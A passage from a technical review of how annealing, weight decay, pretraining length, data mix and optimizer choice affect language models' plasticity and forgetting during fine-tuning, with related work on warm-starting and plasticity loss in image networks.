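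One experiment tested this with three 1.4-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on a trillion tokens of the same data mix but with a different learning rate schedule. All three then received the same SFT on Tülu data. Their final pretraining losses were very similar. The final weight norms closely followed the area under the learning rate curve, and the schedule that kept the learning rate high longest produced the largest weights.

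| Pretraining schedule | Peak learning rate | AlpacaEval, mean of four runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSD (listed as "linear" in the setup) | $10^{-3}$ | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Cosine | $10^{-3}$ | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Cosine | $3\times10^{-4}$ | 1.10 | 0.21 |

The model with the largest weights had the lowest scores. Its SFT training loss was also slightly higher than the other two models' throughout. The higher loss is the more direct sign of rigidity, since it means the model fitted the same examples less well under the same recipe.

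The scores are very low. They are percentages of wins on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so the averages amount to roughly five wins for the first model and nine for the third. Marin's finished 8B model scored 18.3. On the four published runs, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the first model against the third, but about 0.11 for the first against the second, the comparison that holds the peak rate fixed. The first model beat the second in one of the four runs.

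It is also unclear whether the first schedule was linear, as listed in the setup, or WSD, as listed in the results. Linear and cosine schedules with the same peak and end cover the same area, so the team's finding about area makes more sense if the first schedule was WSD, perhaps with a linear decay phase. Either way, all three schedules decayed, so the experiment shows only that a longer stretch at a high learning rate can make a fixed SFT recipe work less well.

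Another result from the 8B run counts against the idea that annealing makes a model rigid. Before the team understood the problem, they guessed that the final learning rate had been too high and lowered it further, from $1.7\times10^{-4}$ to $1.7\times10^{-5}$, over about 100 billion tokens. SFT then went better, when it should have gone worse if annealing made models rigid. In the log of a follow-up run, *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill*, the team rated the change "moderately successful".

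Smaller weights can't be the main reason for that improvement. At every step, weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting. With a setting of 0.05 and roughly 8,000 steps, the weights could have shrunk by about 4% at most. The base model may have improved, or it may have become sharper, so that the same SFT learning rate had more effect. We can't tell which from this run, because its training loss rose slowly while the output layer's weights grew out of control.

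### The effective learning rate

If only relative changes matter, the quantity to watch is the effective learning rate, which for Adam is

$$\eta^{\text{eff}}=\frac{\eta}{\lVert W\rVert}$$

Real transformers are only partly scale-invariant. Each block adds its output to a running signal that bypasses the normalization, so enlarging one block's weights increases its share of the total. Attention multiplies its input by two matrices in a row, so scaling both by $c$ multiplies the block's contribution by $c^2$.

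The ratio still predicts the loss very well. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model four times. The learning rate followed WSD in one run and rose, fell or oscillated in the others. After every step, they rescaled the weights so that the effective rate followed the same path in all four runs. The loss curves nearly coincided, with average gaps of 0.0018 to 0.0026, compared with about 0.011 when only the random initialization changes. Across 26 such comparisons, with models of up to a billion parameters, every gap stayed below 0.005.

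The match was less exact without query-key normalization in attention, which the Llama 3 architecture used by Yano and colleagues lacks. The average gap rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052, still less than the effect of a new random seed. Holding the learned gains fixed made the match much worse, even though it makes the network more scale-invariant. Liu and colleagues conclude that exact symmetry can't be the explanation, but they do not identify the mechanism.

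Weight decay changes the loss mostly by changing this ratio. Without it, the weights keep growing and the effective rate falls even when the nominal rate is constant. To make a run without weight decay follow the loss curve of a run with weight decay of 0.1, Liu and colleagues had to raise the learning rate to about 0.04, more than twenty times the usual peak for that model. They also found that letting the weights grow faster near the end of training made the effective rate fall more steeply and lowered the final loss, so weight growth can partly replace annealing.

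A short calculation shows how the schedule and weight decay together set the size of the weights. At each step, AdamW multiplies the weights by $1-\eta w$, where $w$ is the weight decay setting, and adds an update of length $\eta u$. If the update is roughly at right angles to the weights, their norm $R$ follows

$$R_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta w)^2R_t^2+\eta^2u^2$$

Growth and shrinkage balance when

$$R\approx u\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2w}},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{\eta}{R}\approx\frac{\sqrt{2\eta w}}{u}$$

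Tripling the learning rate makes the weights 1.7 times larger, and tripling the weight decay makes them 1.7 times smaller. Either change raises the effective rate by a factor of 1.7. Two runs with the same product $\eta w$ of learning rate and weight decay therefore settle at the same effective rate and should have similar loss curves, even though their weights differ in size. The difference becomes visible only when someone fine-tunes both models at the same nominal rate.

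The formula gives weights about 3.4 times as large for Marin 8B, at its peak learning rate and a weight decay of 0.05, as for OLMo 2 7B, at its peak learning rate and the usual weight decay of 0.1. This agrees with what the team saw, though both models later annealed and the estimate assumes that $u$ is the same for both.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much annealing shrinks the weights, and so how much of the extra sharpness in annealed models comes from weight size alone. In the 80,000-step example schedules, with a weight decay of 0.1, the learning rate falls faster than the weights can adjust during the WSD decay phase, so they end only about 9% smaller than under a constant rate. Sharpness scales as the inverse square of the weight norm, so this would multiply the Hessian trace by 1.2. If the learning rate instead falls linearly over the whole run, the weights end between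 a quarter and a third smaller, which would roughly double the trace.

Shrinking weights could thus explain a good part of the twofold to threefold increase that Yano and colleagues measured under the linear schedule, but only a little of it under WSD. Under WSD, most of the increase would have to come from a steeper loss. These factors are only a guide because the estimate treats every layer as fully scale-invariant. Measuring the weight norms of the seven models would settle the question and would take little compute.

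All of this concerns pretraining loss. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, and they warn that models with matching loss curves may perform differently on later tasks.

### Weight decay and plasticity

Han and colleagues pretrained Llama 2-style models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with a nominal 1 billion, varying the weight decay within each group. They then fine-tuned the models for three passes over the data at a fixed learning rate, which was $10^{-5}$ for all but the largest model. The fine-tuning tasks included six sets of worked reasoning problems. The best weight decay was as follows.

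| Model | Tokens per parameter | For pretraining loss | After fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row shows the clearest conflict between pretraining and fine-tuning results. Pretraining loss rose from 2.609 to 2.621 and then 2.706 as weight decay increased from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 1.0, yet both higher settings did better than 0.1 after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model with a setting of 1.0 was clearly weaker on five general benchmarks, with an average accuracy of 56% against 61%. Han and colleagues took the 0.1 model from an earlier study by Bordt and Pawelczyk and trained the others themselves, so the models may differ in more than weight decay.

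Han and colleagues propose three reasons for the gain in plasticity. First, a simple linear classifier could read the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the activations of models with high weight decay, so fine-tuning may have less left to do. Second, high weight decay lowers the rank of the attention matrices, so fewer independent directions carry most of their effect. At a weight decay of 1.0, the rank of the query–key matrices fell by about half, while at the default of 0.1 they stayed close to full rank. Third, the models overfit less as weight decay rose, with a narrower gap between training loss and validation loss. They say that the evidence for all three reasons is correlational.

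Their list does not include weight size, although they measured it and found that it fell as weight decay rose. Smaller weights would predict the same result. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the settled weights about 1.7 times smaller, so a fine-tuning rate of $10^{-5}$ acts like one of $1.7\times10^{-5}$. Larger steps might well help, since $10^{-5}$ is a tenth of the SFT rate that Yano and colleagues selected for annealed 1B models.

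*Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), a summary for general readers, argues that weight decay does more than shrink the weights. Its best evidence comes from 216 fine-tuning runs on four of the OLMo 2 models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter. The runs used learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $3\times10^{-5}$ and $6\times10^{-5}$, with several batch sizes and weight decay settings. Models pretrained with more weight decay performed better even when each model was fine-tuned with its own best settings. If weight decay helped only by shrinking the weights, that advantage should have disappeared.

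The sweep stopped at $6\times10^{-5}$, so it may have missed the best learning rate for the models with the largest weights. It also left out the models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, which showed the sharpest conflict between base loss and fine-tuned performance. Still, the learning rates covered a factor of six, while the weights differ in size by a factor of about three between weight decay settings of 0.1 and 1.0, so weight decay probably improves the model in some other way as well.

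Han and colleagues compared general benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning. The more plastic models, which learned the new tasks better, sometimes had larger drops in these scores. A larger effective step would produce this pattern.

### How a fixed recipe can reverse the ranking

Both mechanisms imply that an annealed model needs a lower fine-tuning learning rate than a model trained at a high rate to the end, although one mechanism makes the annealed model a worse starting point and the other makes it a better one. The model trained at a high rate has larger weights and a flatter loss than the annealed model, so it needs larger fine-tuning steps and can tolerate them.

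Suppose a constant-rate model does best with an SFT learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, and an otherwise identical annealed model does best with $10^{-4}$. A rate of $10^{-5}$ is too low for both, but it is a thirtieth of the constant-rate model's best rate and a tenth of the annealed model's, so the constant-rate model seems harder to fine-tune. A rate of $10^{-3}$ is ten times the annealed model's best rate and about three times the constant-rate model's, so the annealed model seems more easily damaged by fine-tuning. Researchers who use one SFT rate for both models therefore determine how the same two models rank, probably without meaning to.

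The Marin results fit the first case. The team started with a fine-tuning recipe that suited models pretrained at lower learning rates. Their model learned too little, and raising the fine-tuning rate helped. The deeper cooldown also fits if annealing made the model respond more strongly to the same recipe.

The best evidence for the second case comes from SmolLM3 3B. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from across its pretraining for a fixed number of steps. Fine-tuning rotated the model's features by about the same amount for all checkpoints from the long phase of constant learning rate. The rotation increased sharply for checkpoints taken after the learning rate began to fall. At high SFT learning rates, forgetting jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models of this kind as shifted toward plasticity, meaning that they learn new features and lose old ones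 more quickly.

The SFT rates that Yano and colleagues selected mostly fit too. Their 8B mid-training set is an exception, with the lowest rates going to the models pretrained at a constant rate. Selecting each rate by a single benchmark adds noise, but noise alone seems unlikely to explain rates that differed by up to a factor of a hundred.

Both Yano and colleagues and Watts and colleagues found an advantage for less annealing even when each model had its own fine-tuning rate, so a difference in the best rate can't fully explain that advantage. Weight size can't fully explain it either, because the noise test by Watts and colleagues corrected for size. At 60 million parameters, annealing therefore seems to cause some real brittleness that a smaller fine-tuning rate does not remove.

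This reconciliation is an inference from separate experiments, because none of these groups reports weight size, sharpness and the best SFT rate for the same models. Someone could test it directly by using Liu and colleagues' rescaling method to pretrain two models with the same effective learning rate schedule, so that they reach the same loss with weights of different size, and then fine-tuning each at many rates. If weight size matters only through the effective rate, the curves of score against the logarithm of the SFT rate should have the same shape and height, with one shifted sideways. Repeating the sweep on an annealed model and a constant-rate model would then show whether the annealed model's curve is only shifted or also has a lower peak.

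## Separating annealing from token count, data and optimizer

An annealed model has also trained on more text than its earlier checkpoints, and often on a different kind of text. If it forgets more during fine-tuning, any of these differences could be the cause. Catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pretraining improves a base model but makes it worse after fine-tuning, therefore has competing explanations. Springer and colleagues, who named the effect, attribute it to the number of pretraining tokens, while Rofin and colleagues attribute it mainly to annealing.

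### Overtraining in OLMo-1B

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, taken between 41 billion and 3.1 trillion tokens, on the Anthropic-HH dialogues. For each checkpoint they tried seven learning rates, kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score and averaged three fine-tuning runs. The base model improved with each checkpoint. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion one, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

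The damage from longer pretraining depended on the task. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, its scores on vision tests kept rising with longer pretraining, but its score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell.

A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show the effect. Its learning rate was also falling, so a falling rate doesn't always lead to overtraining.

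All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the 3-trillion-token checkpoint had been trained on more text and had reached a lower learning rate than the 2.3-trillion-token one. Springer and colleagues point out this confound and designed a second set of experiments to remove it.

### Controlled runs that all anneal to zero

For these experiments, they trained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each run had its own cosine schedule, which decayed the learning rate from a peak of $3\times10^{-4}$ to zero. Runs of the 30-million-parameter model ranged from about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

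Even with equal final learning rates, the longer-trained models were more fragile. With enough noise, perplexity on web text fell and then rose as pretraining got longer, because the model's sensitivity to noise eventually grew faster than the base model improved. The rise began earlier when the noise was stronger.

Springer and colleagues found that, at a given fine-tuning learning rate, the weights moved about the same distance however long the model had been pretrained. The longer-trained models forgot more because they had become more sensitive to changes in their weights.

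Something other than sharpness may cause part of this brittleness. For three of the 30-million-parameter models, Springer and colleagues compared the actual rise in loss with the rise predicted from the Hessian. The prediction was accurate for tiny changes to the weights, but for larger ones the actual loss was much higher. In Watts and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models, the Hessian usually overestimated the damage. One group fine-tuned on news articles and the other on program code, which may explain some of the disagreement. If Springer and colleagues are right about their models, measuring sharpness at the end of pretraining would miss some of the fragility that long training causes.

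The runs all ended at the same learning rate, so a lower final rate can't explain why the longer-trained models were fragile. Annealing still could, because a longer cosine schedule also spends more steps at low rates. With a warmup over the first 10% of training, as in these runs, the rate stays below a tenth of its peak for about the last 18%, which is 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest. The low-rate phase of the longest run was nearly six times as long as the whole of the shortest run. Sharpness can rise when the rate is low, but this takes time, and the longer runs spent far more time at low rates.

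A set of runs at a constant pretraining rate would help here. The paper's appendix has results for "constant" schedules, but these almost certainly refer to fine-tuning, so all the controlled models were annealed. The captions refer to the pretraining settings, but those settings list only a cosine schedule, while the fine-tuning settings list both cosine and constant. The appendix also presents a batch size of 256 as a variation, although 256 was already the pretraining batch size.

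### Fragility in a linear network

Springer and colleagues also prove that longer training can cause overtraining in a simple model with no learning rate schedule. The model multiplies its input by two $d\times d$ matrices, and their product $W_1W_2$ is trained to match a fixed matrix $A$. The singular values of $A$, $\sigma_1>\sigma_2>\dots>\sigma_d$, measure the strength of its separate features. Starting from very small weights, the model learns these features one at a time, strongest first.

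Suppose that it has learned the first $n$ features, and we add independent noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight. The expected loss is then

$$\tilde L_n=\sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2+2d\gamma^2\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i+\text{constant}$$

The first sum is the error from features that the model hasn't learned yet. The second is the damage that noise does to those it has learned. Learning one more feature changes the total by

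$$\tilde L_n-\tilde L_{n-1}=(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

With $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.1$, learning a feature lowers the noisy loss if the feature's strength is above 2 and raises it if the strength is below 2. A feature of strength 5 lowers the loss by 15, while a feature of strength 1 raises it by 1. The model learns weak features last, so after some point in training, every new feature makes the noisy model worse. Halving the noise lowers the threshold to 0.5, so that point comes later.

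Fine-tuning on a related task works similarly. If the new task needs feature $n$ at strength $\sigma_n^{\text{ft}}$, fine-tuning moves the feature there and adds $(\sigma_n^{\text{ft}}-\sigma_n)^2$ to the pretraining loss. A feature the model never learned stays at zero and adds nothing. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in pretraining and 3 in the new task. Learning it lowers the pretraining loss by 1, but fine-tuning then raises that loss by 4, so the model would have ended with a lower pretraining loss if pretraining had stopped before it learned the feature. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights reduces this increase, but the model then learns the new task less well.

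The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, which arguably amounts to a learning rate that is always low, the condition that Rofin and colleagues blame. In this model, however, a higher rate would not have kept the fragility down through the $2/\eta$ stability limit. The largest Hessian eigenvalue reaches $4\sigma_1$ when the model learns its first feature and does not rise afterward, so a constant learning rate low enough for the first feature would also allow all the others. The Hessian trace, which determines the damage from small random noise, is $4d(\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_n)$ and grows with every feature.

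The linear network result makes it plausible that token count has its own effect, but it may not carry over to language models. A language model doesn't learn its features in as strict an order as a linear network does, and a new task can change many of them at once.

### The SmolLM3 checkpoints

Rofin and colleagues saw feature drift and forgetting jump at the start of SmolLM3 3B's decay phase. This is the best evidence that annealing matters more than token count.

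Before the jump, feature drift in SmolLM3 stayed flat while the model trained at a constant learning rate for 10 trillion tokens, or about 3,300 per parameter. OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 per parameter when it showed overtraining. If a large number of tokens per parameter were enough to cause the effect, drift in SmolLM3 should have grown well before the learning rate fell.

But forgetting can jump without overtraining, which requires the extra forgetting to outweigh the improvement in the base model. Rofin and colleagues plot the difference between a checkpoint's scores before and after fine-tuning. If annealing raised the base score by three points but made fine-tuning lower the score by two points more, the annealed model would forget more and still end up one point ahead.

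The data also changed when the learning rate did. According to *SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face's account of its model, pretraining had three stages with different data mixes.

| Tokens seen | Learning rate | Web | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 trillion | Constant | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| 8 to 10 trillion | Constant | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 10 to 11.1 trillion | Falling to zero | 63% | 24% | 13% |

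The final stage also introduced instruction and reasoning datasets, so a checkpoint from the decay phase differs from earlier ones in its learning rate, the balance of subjects in its training data and its exposure to worked answers.

The data change at 8 trillion tokens is a useful partial control because the learning rate was constant at the time. It moved 10 percentage points of the mix from web text to code and mathematics, and the change at 10 trillion tokens moved 12. Although the two shifts were similar in size, feature drift jumped only after the second, so the balance of web text, code and mathematics is unlikely to be the cause.

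The new instruction and reasoning data remains a confound. It might reduce forgetting, since a model that has already seen questions and answers should need to change less when it learns to follow instructions. It might also increase forgetting, if the model had begun to reorganize its features around this kind of text and fine-tuning then pushed them further. There is no constant-rate run with the final data mix to show which happened.

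In a short continuation of SmolLM3 by Rofin and colleagues, annealing did not raise sharpness when both runs used the same data. This is only weak evidence for the data explanation, because the decay lasted 1,000 steps, compared with about 470,000 in the original run at the batch size that Hugging Face reports. The test took more than 50 hours on four GPUs, and a decay of the original length would have taken well over a year on the same hardware.

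Rofin and colleagues call their evidence correlational, and they conclude that annealing drives overtraining "rather than token budget alone", which leaves open that token count also contributes. The SmolLM3 results support this conclusion fairly well, but they don't show that token count has no effect.

### Evidence for each cause

Annealing has the better experimental support. Watts and colleagues varied the length of the decay, and Yano and colleagues varied annealing during mid-training. Both held the number of tokens and the data fixed and found that more annealing made the fine-tuned models worse, so neither token count nor a change of data can explain the differences.

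The evidence that token count matters without annealing is weaker. When Yano and colleagues lengthened pretraining from 350 billion to 2 trillion tokens, the SFT average fell by 4.0 points for the constant-rate model and by 4.1 on average for the six annealed ones. If annealing were the whole cause of overtraining, the constant-rate model's score should have dropped much less. But the longer runs also used batches four times as large, which reduces gradient noise much as a lower learning rate does, so in that respect even the constant-rate model trained under conditions closer to annealing.

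The controlled runs of Springer and colleagues mix the two causes. Let $F(T,D)$ be the forgetting of a model trained on $T$ tokens, the last $D$ of them at low learning rates. In these runs $D$ was a fixed fraction $c$ of $T$, so the difference between a run of length $T_1$ and a longer one of length $T_2$ has two parts:

$$F(T_2,cT_2)-F(T_1,cT_1)=\underbrace{F(T_2,cT_1)-F(T_1,cT_1)}_{\text{more tokens, same low-rate phase}}+\underbrace{F(T_2,cT_2)-F(T_2,cT_1)}_{\text{same tokens, longer low-rate phase}}$$

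Watts and colleagues found that a longer decay phase made the frontier worse at a fixed token count, which is evidence that the second part is positive. Some of the fragility that Springer and colleagues found therefore probably comes from the longer low-rate phase. How much is unclear, because the schedules and model sizes differ and none of these groups measured the first part by itself.

I think the most likely reading is that both matter.

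 Annealing makes a model more fragile at a fixed token count, and longer training may add to that fragility even at a constant rate.

### An experiment to separate the causes

WSD allows a clean test with fairly little extra compute, because one constant-rate run can supply models at every training length. A researcher could train a 60-million-parameter model on a single data mix, then compare versions trained on 12, 48 and 192 billion tokens in total. Each length would need a version with no decay, one with decay over the last 2.4 billion tokens and one with decay over the last 20% of training. The decay branches would add about 29% to the compute used by the main run. Fine-tuning every version at many learning rates would then show how forgetting changes with training length.

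| If forgetting depends only on | No decay | Decay of 2.4 billion tokens | Decay over the last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | Rises with length | Rises by the same amount | Rises by the same amount |
| Final learning rate | Flat | Flat but higher | Flat at the same higher level |
| Time at low rates | Flat | Flat but higher | Rises with length |

The result could easily be a mixture. For example, if forgetting rose slowly as training got longer without decay, but faster with a fixed decay phase, longer training would be making models more vulnerable to annealing.

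To test the role of data, the same researcher could start four branches from one constant-rate checkpoint. Two would keep the old data mix and two would switch to a new one. Only one branch in each pair would anneal. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face promised to release intermediate checkpoints and published the exact data weights, so the main obstacle is compute. Training the original model took 24 days on 384 GPUs. At that speed, a full-length decay phase would need about 22,000 GPU-hours per branch, and a 100-billion-token decay would need about 2,000.

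### The pretraining optimizer

Two models pretrained on the same number of tokens with the same schedule can still forget different amounts during fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues compared AdamW with sharpness-aware minimization, which moves the weights slightly uphill in loss before computing each gradient and so favors flatter regions. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with a cosine schedule, then fine-tuned them on code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the sharpness-aware model.

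The gap between the AdamW and sharpness-aware models widened as pretraining got longer. On code, music and mathematics, the AdamW models became more fragile once their base loss had fallen to around 3.43, while the sharpness-aware models' performance after fine-tuning kept improving. Long training and annealing therefore don't make overtraining inevitable, at least at this model size and up to this training length.

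Muon's effect on the outcome is less predictable. For each weight matrix, an idealized version of Muon takes the singular value decomposition of the gradient, $P\Sigma Q^\top$, and steps along $PQ^\top$, which gives every direction in the gradient equal weight regardless of its singular value. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW, but AdamW gave the better frontier after fine-tuning once pretraining was long enough.

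This reversal doesn't depend on choosing base models by pretraining loss. The ranking still reversed when Li and colleagues searched the pretraining settings for each optimizer's best possible frontier. They suggest two reasons why the reversal happens at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. At 40 tokens per parameter, Muon's advantage in pretraining loss shrank as models grew, and its forgetting increased relative to AdamW's.

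The crossover changes much less with model size when measured in total tokens. On mathematics, it falls from 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest model to 10 for the largest, but only from 9.6 billion to 6 billion total tokens. The total amount of data may therefore matter more here than the amount per parameter, although the crossover also varied with the fine-tuning dataset.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how clearly a model separates the right answer from the wrong ones. Before a model turns its outputs into probabilities, it gives each possible token a score called a logit. The margin-to-spread ratio is

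$$\rho=\frac{\text{correct logit}-\text{mean of the wrong logits}}{\text{standard deviation of the wrong logits}}$$

If the correct logit is 10 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 4. Adding random noise with the same standard deviation to every logit would leave at least 84% of the wrong answers below the correct one, on average. With a ratio of 2, that minimum falls to 57%. In the language models tested, Muon had the higher ratio after short pretraining and AdamW had the higher ratio after long pretraining, matching the fine-tuning results.

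They prove a similar trend for a simple memory that stores $N$ random facts in a $d\times d$ matrix, using ordinary gradient descent in place of AdamW. After one update, gradient descent's ratio rises relative to Muon's as $N/d$ increases, approaching $3\pi/8$ (about 1.18) times Muon's. This advantage is modest, but simulations with many steps showed the same trend. The proof involves no annealing, so it supports the idea that the amount of data can affect fragility by itself.

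The optimizer used for fine-tuning complicates the comparison. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained small GPT-2 models with AdamW and with Muon, then fine-tuned each model with each optimizer. On mathematics, instruction following and code, using the same optimizer in both stages always gave the best frontier. Fine-tuning a Muon model only with AdamW could therefore make Muon pretraining look worse than it is.

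Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by fine-tuning their Muon models with both optimizers. They agree that AdamW models do better when fine-tuned with AdamW, but found that neither optimizer was consistently better for Muon models.

A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers can't explain the main annealing results. Watts and colleagues used AdamW for both stages in their decay-length experiment, and Rofin and colleagues used it to fine-tune SmolLM3, which was also pretrained with AdamW. But such a mismatch limits how far those results apply to models pretrained with Muon.

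## Warm-starting and loss of plasticity in other networks

The worry that training makes a network less able to learn from new data is older than the work on annealed language models. It comes mostly from experiments on small image classifiers, which researchers can retrain from scratch with little compute to see how much an earlier round of training harmed later learning.

### Warm-starting

A company that receives new data every day would like to resume training from yesterday's model, a practice called warm-starting. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ash and Adams trained an 18-layer network on a random half of the training images until it converged, and then on all of them. For comparison, they trained a second network from random weights on all the images.

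Both networks fitted the training images perfectly. On held-out images, the warm-started network scored 51.7% and the fresh one 56.2% with stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, the scores were 74.4% and 78.0%. The two halves of the data came from the same distribution, so a difference between them can't explain the gap. The gap nearly disappeared on photographs of house numbers, where the warm-started network scored 93.5% and the fresh one 93.6% with Adam. Warm-starting never lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, whose loss is convex, by as much as one percentage point.

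The damage also appeared early. In *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) reproduced the gap after training with Adam on the first half of the data for only 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), before the network had fitted all of its training images.

Ash and Adams closed the gap with a method they call shrink and perturb. Before the second stage, they multiply every weight by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise:

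$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

In a simple network of $L$ layers, with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) and no bias terms or normalization, shrinking the weights multiplies the final scores by $\lambda^L$. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the network becomes less confident. For example, with three layers, $\lambda=0.6$ and two classes whose scores differ by 10, shrinking reduces the difference to 2.2 and the probability of the favored class from 99.995% to about 90%. If that class is correct, the gradient at the output grows about 2,000-fold.

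In a warm-started network, new images produce much larger gradients than familiar ones. Ash and Adams suggest that shrinking the weights helps by making these gradients more even. When they supplied the images 1,000 at a time, shrinking with $\lambda=0.6$ matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch each time and took much less training. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) also reports good results for the method. In a larger image network, it occasionally beat training from scratch.

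### The learning rate in the second stage

Ash and Adams ran both stages of their main experiments at a constant learning rate of 0.001, the lowest rate in the usual schedule for these networks, normally reached near the end of training. They also tried combinations of three learning rates, up to 0.1, and four batch sizes across the two stages. Some warm-started networks then matched fresh ones but took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with the weights they started from, so the second stage had apparently erased most of the effect of the first.

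Berariu and colleagues found that a second-stage learning rate ten times higher removed much of the gap. They suggest that a pretrained network already ignores backgrounds and other irrelevant details, which makes its gradients less noisy and lets it settle in a narrower minimum. A higher rate magnifies the remaining noise. The result fits this explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that the higher rate helps by erasing the effects of the first stage.

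Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, trained a network first on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2% of the training set, and then on the full set for 160 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% per epoch, so if the first stage lasted 100 epochs, the rate had fallen to about 0.005 when the network first saw the rest of the images. When the rate kept falling through the second stage, the network ended up less accurate than one trained on all the images throughout. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 for the second stage, the gap disappeared.

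The weights reached at a low learning rate therefore did no lasting harm in this experiment, as long as the second stage started at a high rate. Pawlak does not report results for a fresh network trained on the full set from a rate of 0.005, which would show how much of the original gap came from the low rate alone.

Raising the learning rate again for a second stage of training does not always undo the effects of the first. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) trained image networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. When the learning rate rose and fell in each stage and the size of the weights was held fixed, final accuracy was the same however much data the first stage used. When the weights were allowed to grow, the same schedule left a gap in final accuracy, because larger weights reduce the effective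 learning rate. Accuracy was worst when the weights grew and the learning rate decayed continuously across both stages.

### Long sequences of tasks

A network that recovers from one earlier stage of training may still deteriorate over many. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) turned ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, into thousands of small tasks. For each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart by making 250 passes through 1,200 training images. It scored up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did only slightly better than a linear classifier at some learning rates and worse at others.

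In another of their experiments, a network learned 100 image classes, adding five at a time while still training on all the earlier images. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.0008 in each round and returned to 0.1 for the next. This kind of reset worked for Pawlak after one stage, but here it did not prevent a loss that built up over 20 rounds.

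Dohare and colleagues found that many units in these networks had stopped responding. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't reactivate it. The remaining units also became more alike, and in several experiments the weights kept growing. Lyle and colleagues note that other researchers have linked the loss of plasticity to changes in the curvature of the loss function. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that several of these mechanisms can act independently, so fixing one may leave the others in place.

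As a remedy, Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which gives new random weights to the least-used units during training. In the 100-class experiment, it reset about one unit every 200 steps in a 512-unit layer, and the network no longer fell behind one trained from scratch.

### What carries over to language models

The warm-start gap is a failure to generalize, since the network still fits its training data. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) distinguishes the ability to fit training data (trainability) from the ability to generalize (generalizability). In pretraining, a language model sees most text only once, so its training loss already reflects how well it predicts new text, and there is little room for a generalization gap. SFT often repeats a small dataset, so a gap could appear there more easily.

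Language models also go through only a few training stages, and Dohare and colleagues say plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. But the comparison is imperfect because each stage can be very long.

The biggest difference is that starting again from random weights is rarely a serious alternative to fine-tuning. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning a 40-million-parameter language model on 300,000 characters of Python worked as well as training one from scratch on roughly 1,000 times as much Python.

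Pretraining hurt small models when Python data was plentiful. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch. Small pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data they needed to come within 1% of their best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They did not optimize the fine-tuning settings for these models, and say better settings might have removed the problem.

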